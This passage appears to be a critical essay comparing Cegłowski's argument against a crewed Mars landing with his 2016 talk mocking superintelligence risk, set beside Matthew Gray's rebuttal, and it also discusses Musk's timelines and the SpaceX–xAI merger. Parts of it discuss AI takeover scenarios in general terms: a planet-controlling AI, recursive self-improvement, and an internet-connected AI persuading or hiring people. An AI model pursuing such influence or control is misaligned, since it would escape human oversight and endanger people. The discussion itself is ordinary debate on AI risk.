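People could also hide on Earth. Thorstad mentions evidence that the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs killed every land mammal over five kilograms. Smaller ones survived without technology, on a planet that still had air, water and normal gravity. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith argue more generally in *A City on Mars* (2023) that even after a terrible catastrophe, Earth would be a better place to live than Mars.

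Anyone who could build closed-loop life support for Mars could put the same equipment in a bunker or on a remote island without paying for rockets. Engineers could test it there for years, and the occupants could leave if it broke.

*Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, compares off-world colonies with "planetary lifeboats", shelters on Earth that might bring a small population through a pandemic, a nuclear or volcanic winter, or catastrophic climate change. A colony would work in much the same way but would be far more isolated. That isolation would help most against disasters that could reach a shelter on Earth, such as an AI that controlled the planet and could presumably find a bunker.

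Another advantage of colonies is that people might want them for other reasons. The essay mentions research and further exploration. A bunker built only to survive a global catastrophe would be an easy target for budget cuts, and its occupants might get bored and leave.

Still, refuges on Earth would protect against much of the pandemic risk, which accounts for most of the benefit in the table. Mars would then add protection only against disasters that a settlement there would survive and the refuges would not. It would also be odd to start with Mars when nobody has yet shown that a sealed community can support itself for decades on Earth.

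### Dangers that settlement could create

Some critics think settling space would make extinction more likely. Thorstad cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney, who argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settlement could contribute to military conflict. Two self-sufficient planets could each survive the other's destruction, which might make war between them easier to contemplate. The Weinersmiths also worry about conflict over territory.

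A civilization that mined asteroids would learn to move them, and anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one toward it. Ord considers this so dangerous that he opposes research into deflecting asteroids. By his figures, the natural risk is so small that a one-in-a-million chance of someone misusing the technology over a century would cancel the benefit of protection from natural impacts.

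A defender can reply that settling Mars does not require moving asteroids, and that a second civilization might also have good effects. *Security Among The Stars*, a detailed appraisal of settlement and existential risk, considers how such a civilization might change whom people on Earth care about. Because nobody can usefully quantify effects like these, they are a reason to distrust precise claims about how much safer Mars would make humanity, including those in the table, but they do not show that settlement would do more harm than good.

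### Musk's timetable and the turn to the Moon

In his chronology of Musk's promises, Cegłowski describes the landing as "always receding over the horizon". That is true of Musk's optimistic dates. In 2011 he hoped to have a person on Mars by 2021, and by March 2025 his best case was 2029. His pessimistic date barely changed. It was 2031 in both 2011 and 2021, and in 2025 he called 2031 the more likely year.

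Musk promised uncrewed flights to Mars for 2018, then 2020, then 2022, and missed each date. In May 2025 he planned to send five Starships in the 2026 launch window, followed by 20, 100 and 500 in the next three windows.

As of early December 2026, SpaceX appears to have sent no Starships to Mars. Starship first reached orbit only on 28 September, according to Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test* (2026). On its next flight, in November, it released 26 satellites, spent about 22 hours in space and returned to Texas, where the launch tower caught it. At the end of October, NextLiftoff's *Starship launch schedule* listed only one flight after the November one, a test of the lunar lander near Earth in June 2027 at the earliest. Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, writes that the rocket "still has major capabilities to demonstrate" before its missions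 to the Moon and Mars.

By then Musk had changed his priorities. In January 2025 he had called the Moon "a distraction". In February 2026 he announced that SpaceX had shifted its focus to a "self-growing city" there, which he thought it could build in less than ten years. He now expects to begin a city on Mars in five to seven years and gives 20 to 30 years for it to become self-growing, which means 2046 to 2056. (Cegłowski's timeline gives 2056 to 2066, an error of ten years.)

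Musk favors the Moon because ships can leave for it every ten days and arrive in two, so engineers can learn from their mistakes much faster than they could with Mars. But the short trip also makes the Moon worse insurance against a pandemic, because an infected passenger could arrive before showing any symptoms. In 2017, Musk argued that the Moon was a poor place to become multiplanetary because it is small, has no atmosphere and has fewer resources than Mars.

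Cegłowski thinks the bigger change was SpaceX's merger with Musk's AI company, xAI, that same month. Musk used to say that SpaceX could not go public before it reached Mars, because shareholders would never approve of spending so much on a settlement. Now the company has shareholders to satisfy and an AI business to fund, so Cegłowski concludes that it can no longer carry out Musk's plan.

SpaceX's accounts partly support Cegłowski. In the first quarter of 2026, its capital spending was $7.7 billion on AI and $1.1 billion on its space business. But he is too sure that the damage is permanent. Under the terms in the filing, Musk controls the shareholder vote, so other investors could not easily stop him from spending money on Mars. He also has an unusual incentive to do so. According to Roytburg, the board granted him a billion shares that he receives only if SpaceX reaches a market value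 of $7.5 trillion and a million people live permanently on Mars.

The turn to the Moon may help Cegłowski's own cause, the robotic exploration of Mars. He writes that while Musk was promising to land on Mars within two years, there was little point in proposing robotic missions that Starship would soon make obsolete.

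## How the Mars essay resembles his case against AI risk

In October 2016, six years before the Mars essay, Cegłowski gave a talk about AI at a conference in Zagreb, titled *Superintelligence* and subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". In it, he mocked the idea that humanity must leave Earth or die out. He does not mention the talk in the Mars essay, but the two texts share several arguments and a few nearly identical lines.

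### The 2016 talk

Cegłowski was answering a book, also called *Superintelligence*, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligent AI might wipe out humanity. Cegłowski begins with the argument's premises: thinking minds exist and consist of ordinary matter, nothing in physics caps intelligence at the human level, and computers can still become much smaller and faster. The remaining premises are that an AI would work at the speed of electronics and would try to improve itself to pursue its goals, whatever they were. Once it could design AI as well as people can, each version might quickly build a better one. The resulting AI could destroy humanity in pursuit of a goal as trivial as making paper clips.

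Matthew Gray, also credited as Matthew Graves, replied to Cegłowski point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI. Gray praises Cegłowski's summary of Bostrom's argument but corrects one premise. Bostrom claims that self-improvement would help an AI achieve many different goals, not that every AI would want to improve itself.

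Cegłowski attacks the case for AI risk both on its own arguments (the inside view) and on how similar claims and their believers have fared (the outside view). To illustrate the outside view, he imagines people in robes who come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Even if they won the argument, everything else about them would suggest a cult.

Cegłowski disputes the argument for AI risk itself, doubting that intelligence brings as much power as Bostrom thinks, or that an AI would want power at all. To show the limits of intelligence, he points out that Stephen Hawking could not talk a cat into a carrier, and that Australian soldiers with machine guns lost a campaign against emus in the 1930s. His example of intelligence without ambition is his roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. He also objects to the belief's effect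 on people, because he thinks that believing in superintelligence makes them grandiose and manipulative.

### What the two texts share

| Argument | The talk on AI (2016) | The Mars essay (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| The belief is a religion | "Religion 2.0" | "The Mars Religion" |
| Its followers think humanity must expand or die | "leave our planet and colonize the galaxy, or to die out" | "spread to the stars or die" |
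| The stakes are too heavy for whatever has to bear them | "a heavy thing to lay on the shoulders of a twenty year old developer" | "some heavy stuff to lay on a small, rocky world" |
| A grand cause crowds out useful work | People contemplate the infinite "instead of fixing the drains" | The money for astronauts could start "the greatest era of discovery in history" |
| Nobody can improve a tightly connected system part by part | Brains are "massively interconnected" | In life support, "all the subcomponents interact" |

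Cegłowski means different things by "religion" in the two texts. In the talk, he compares the beliefs themselves to religious ones. A superintelligence would be all-powerful and all-knowing, its arrival is urgent, its prophets need money, and he counts four ways it might make people immortal. In the Mars essay, he means that people believe so firmly that neither facts nor reason can move them. That is easier to test, because one can check whether NASA changed its plan when the facts changed. He argues that the plan stayed the same even though robots improved and biologists found life deep in the Earth's crust. But agencies also keep old plans because of contracts, jobs and elections, and Cegłowski himself says that NASA has learned how to survive in Congress.

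In the talk, Cegłowski says that people who fear AI must also adopt several strange beliefs, including ones about molecular machines, the resurrection of the dead, and settling the galaxy. He admits he has "never understood precisely why" expansion is on the list. Gray replies that beliefs can cluster and still be separate, so a person can worry about AI and think expanding across the galaxy is mostly a waste.

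Some famous people both fear AI and support settling Mars, but fear of AI weakens the case for settlement as often as it strengthens it. Anyone who agrees with Hassabis that a hostile AI would follow people to Mars has less reason to build a refuge there.

Other critics explicitly group space settlement with AI risk. Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, described in Naked Capitalism's *Book Review* (2025), attacks both Musk's plans for space and Bostrom's ideas about AI. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* examines a longer list of beliefs that critics combine under a single acronym, including extropianism, the belief that people should settle space and become, or create, minds very unlike human ones. Cegłowski's "transhumanist worldview" in the Mars essay is a similar grouping and has the same weakness, which is that an objection to one belief in the group does not count against the rest.

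Cegłowski's complaint about crowding out is stronger for Mars than for AI. NASA's human spaceflight program has a budget, and he can say how many probes the same money would buy. In AI the scarce resource is mostly attention, and Gray thinks attention to one danger probably draws attention to related ones. Gray adds that the long-term problems look harder, so researchers need to start on them earlier. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) defends a milder version of Cegłowski's view. The organization takes long-term risks seriously but complains that superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models urgently need governance. Neither side measures how much attention one worry takes from the other.

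The most technical argument the texts share is about connected systems. In the talk, Cegłowski says he cannot find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it, and repeat until he is the greatest neurosurgeon who ever lived, because the brain is too interconnected. He says an AI may be just as interconnected. In the Mars essay, he makes the same point about life support.

But engineers can improve even a tangled system by repeatedly testing the whole of it. This takes years for life support, because each test has to last as long as the mission. Software tests don't have that limit. As Gray points out, an AI that found a faster way to do its calculations could install the change and restart. It could also copy itself and modify the copy. A tangled system is much easier to improve if a full test takes days or weeks.

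### Enormous numbers and tiny probabilities

"Enormous numbers multiplied by tiny probabilities are the hallmark of AI alarmism," Cegłowski says in the talk. He quotes a passage in which Bostrom calculates that if the happiness of each possible future life were one teardrop of joy, the tears could refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia.

Suppose a trillion people may live in the future, and a project has one chance in a million of saving them all. Its expected benefit is 10¹² × 10⁻⁶, or a million lives. A program that is certain to save 100,000 people from malaria looks ten times worse. If a critic objects that the real chance is one in a billion, a supporter can answer that the future might hold a thousand trillion people, and the expected benefit is a million lives again. Nobody can check either number, so a supporter can assume a future population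 large enough to outweigh any present need, which Cegłowski calls a "parlor trick".

Cegłowski says that when he was a child under communism, the authorities explained shortages by saying that they had to fix the world first, and comfort would follow. He thinks the technology industry has a similar excuse for ignoring poverty in California.

This is now a standard objection to longtermism, a word Cegłowski does not use. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) traces the outlook partly to Bostrom, who coined the term "existential risk" in 2002 and later founded an Oxford institute that took money from Musk. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, describes longtermism as an outgrowth of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar or hour and that originally focused on global poverty and factory farming.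 Cegłowski had complained about a similar drift from malaria to the far future, though a movement can add a cause without abandoning its old ones.

The objection works only when the probabilities are tiny. Ord puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10 over the century. If that were right, the danger to the eight billion people now alive would be enough to justify trying to reduce it. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9.9% would save eight million of them in expectation, without counting anyone unborn. One can reject Ord's estimate, which is a judgment and not a measurement, but then the dispute is about how likely the disaster is, not about multiplying by trillions of future people.

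The objection applies more strongly to Mars than to AI. Preventing an AI catastrophe would save the people alive at the time, whereas a Mars settlement would save only the settlers and their descendants if everyone on Earth died. Nearly all the settlement's value as a backup therefore lies in future generations, or in the survival of the species for its own sake. Cegłowski made an argument in 2016 that would have applied directly to Musk's plan, but he left it out of the Mars essay and kept only the joke about heavy stakes.

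### Resemblance to a religion

The outside view is reasonable advice for someone who cannot check an argument. Cegłowski takes it partly from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had read several alternative histories by cranks and found each one convincing, although they contradicted each other. Alexander concluded that he should put very little trust in his sense of being persuaded on such subjects. Cegłowski had the same trouble with late-night radio shows about UFOs.

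The difficulty is that a true warning of catastrophe would also attract urgent people who asked for money. Suppose that 5% of strange predictions of disaster are true, and that 80% of the false ones and 40% of the true ones gather a following that looks like a cult. These figures are invented. Seeing such a following should lower one's confidence in a prediction from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 2.6%

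That is a real reduction, but a 2.6% chance of human extinction would still deserve a great deal of attention. A cult-like following isn't evidence for or against a warning if true warnings attract such followings as often as false ones do.

Gray makes this point with three examples. Anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many people before them had wrongly thought they could fly would have lost. If the plant scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone taking the outside view would have dismissed him too. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and we can tell them apart by looking at their arguments and results. Gray accepts that a strange appearance is some evidence against an idea, but thinks it matters much less once one has heard the arguments.

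The outside view's result also depends on the choice of comparison. Cegłowski compares people who fear AI with a UFO cult. Gray lists respected AI researchers who are worried, such as Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, and thinks that surface appearances favor the worriers. Cegłowski also offers a third comparison at the start of the talk, with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and nobody thinks they were a cult. Each comparison leads to a different answer, and choosing among them requires looking at the arguments, which the outside view was supposed to make unnecessary.

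Cegłowski has a much better comparison for Mars than for AI risk. He expects budget committees to redesign the program forever, as they did with the Space Shuttle and the space station. The same agency ran those projects, with the same source of money and similar technology, so their history is good evidence about cost and delay. It is weaker evidence about whether the trip is worth making, and he does not rely on it for that.

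### Different evidence, different standards

The essay would lose very little without the section "The Mars Religion", because its case rests on radiation, life support, microbes and prices. In the sequel, Cegłowski starts from the orbits of Earth and Mars. His talk on AI risk has no comparable foundation. Half of its arguments are about the believers. The rest address the risk itself, but apart from a few remarks about how neural networks work, they are analogies with cats, emus and castaways.

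He also asks his audiences for different things. In the Mars essay he wants people to treat the landing as "an aerospace project" and argue about it on the merits. In the talk he wants to "vaccinate" his listeners against an argument, and at the end he tells them not to let the geniuses in charge of their industry talk them into anything. He says what would change his mind about microbes but names no such condition for AI. Gray, by contrast, lists five propositions and says that giving up any one of them would make the talk much more persuasive. They include the claims that an AI could grow in power without becoming more benevolent and that self-improvement could produce doubling times closer to weeks than years.

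Cegłowski's most serious inconsistency is in how he handles ignorance. Because nobody knows whether microbes from a spacecraft could survive on Mars, he concludes that people should stay away for now. Nobody understands minds either, and he compares the present state of knowledge about them to seventeenth-century alchemy, before chemists could weigh a gas. Yet he concludes that people should stop worrying about superintelligence, when by his reasoning about microbes they should be careful about building it.

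The story of the bomb has the same problem. As he tells it, the physicists could trust their answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were simple and fairly well understood. If the theory of mind is still alchemy, nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI.

His pessimism about engineering is also a reason for caution. He argues that nobody will manage to program a moral code that survives thousands of rounds of self-modification when "we can't even build a secure webcam." In the Mars essay, he treats a similar lack of reliable machinery as a reason not to launch. Gray accepts the point about AI and says it is a good reason not to attempt anything that has to work the first time. MIRI would rather study systems with limited tasks that can tolerate mistakes.

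Cegłowski can answer that the dangers on Mars are better documented. Astronauts lose bone, and in his article on Artemis II he could point to photographs of holes in a heat shield. In 2016 there was no comparable evidence of a superintelligence misbehaving. That was a fair reason to give the fear of AI less weight, but it depended on the evidence available at the time.

### The talk after ten years

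Cegłowski appears to have published nothing since then that reconsiders the talk, or that discusses longtermism, effective altruism or the abilities of current AI at any length. In *New Martian Writing*, Cegłowski (2026) promises to keep writing on "all sorts of topics", but the posts on his site from February 2025 to March 2026 are all about spaceflight. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk again in June 2026, quoting his line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment". The quotation omits his qualifier, "given our current technology", and that technology has changed since the talk.

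In 2017 Gray conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem", and compared the subject with designing airplanes, where a full test can kill the pilot, so engineers have to rely more on theory than someone building a sand castle does. Researchers can now run experiments in which they put working AI systems into test situations and watch for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior that conflicts with what the developers want. These tests don't remove the difficulty, because a superintelligence might behave differently from today's systems.

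Cegłowski's roommate is a weak analogy for the systems that companies build. Gray replied that companies can make money from an AI that solves more practical problems, but not from one that only plays World of Warcraft. Cegłowski expected a highly intelligent machine to lose interest in its task and perhaps write poems about paper clips, but companies have since trained AI agents to carry out long tasks with little supervision.

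The cat argument has also aged badly. Cegłowski used it to argue that an AI on a server would have to talk people into things, and that a large advantage in intelligence might not help. Gray answered that people, unlike cats, respond to language and money, so an AI with an internet connection could persuade them or hire them. Huge numbers of people now talk with chatbots, and many ask them for advice, so it is hard to maintain that a mind without a body would have little influence. But giving advice falls far short of getting control of a factory, so the emu example may still be relevant.

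Cegłowski's doubts about self-improvement have fared a little better, since nobody has seen an AI become thousands of times smarter over a weekend. But Gray described a more ordinary feedback loop. Engineers already used computer chips to design better chips, and Gray expected them to use machine learning to improve machine learning in a similar way.

Cegłowski may be right that an AI cannot find the part of itself that is good at AI and keep enlarging it. But it does not have to, because it can help build its successor by running experiments, much as human researchers do. He also wrongly predicted that people would have to look after a young AI "for decades" before it was capable of much. Gray pointed out in 2017 that the Go program AlphaGo was about two years old when it played the champion Lee Sedol, who was 33, after roughly as many training games.

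Cegłowski was right about other things. He said in 2016 that progress was coming from "absolutely massive amounts of data" and fairly simple neural networks. Companies went on to build large language models largely this way, although better algorithms and far more computing power mattered too. He expected this reliance on data to increase demand for personal data and make surveillance easier. The US government has since come into open conflict over surveillance with the AI company Anthropic, which did not want officials to use its models for mass surveillance of Americans.

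He also warned that fear of a machine taking over the world would give ambitious people an excuse to take it over first. His favorite example was Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, who was running OpenAI by the time it released ChatGPT. Cegłowski also listed Musk among the people Bostrom's argument had persuaded, and Musk now controls one company that builds both AI and the rockets for Mars. The warning applies even if superintelligence is possible, and it matters even more who owns such a machine if Bostrom is right about what it could do.
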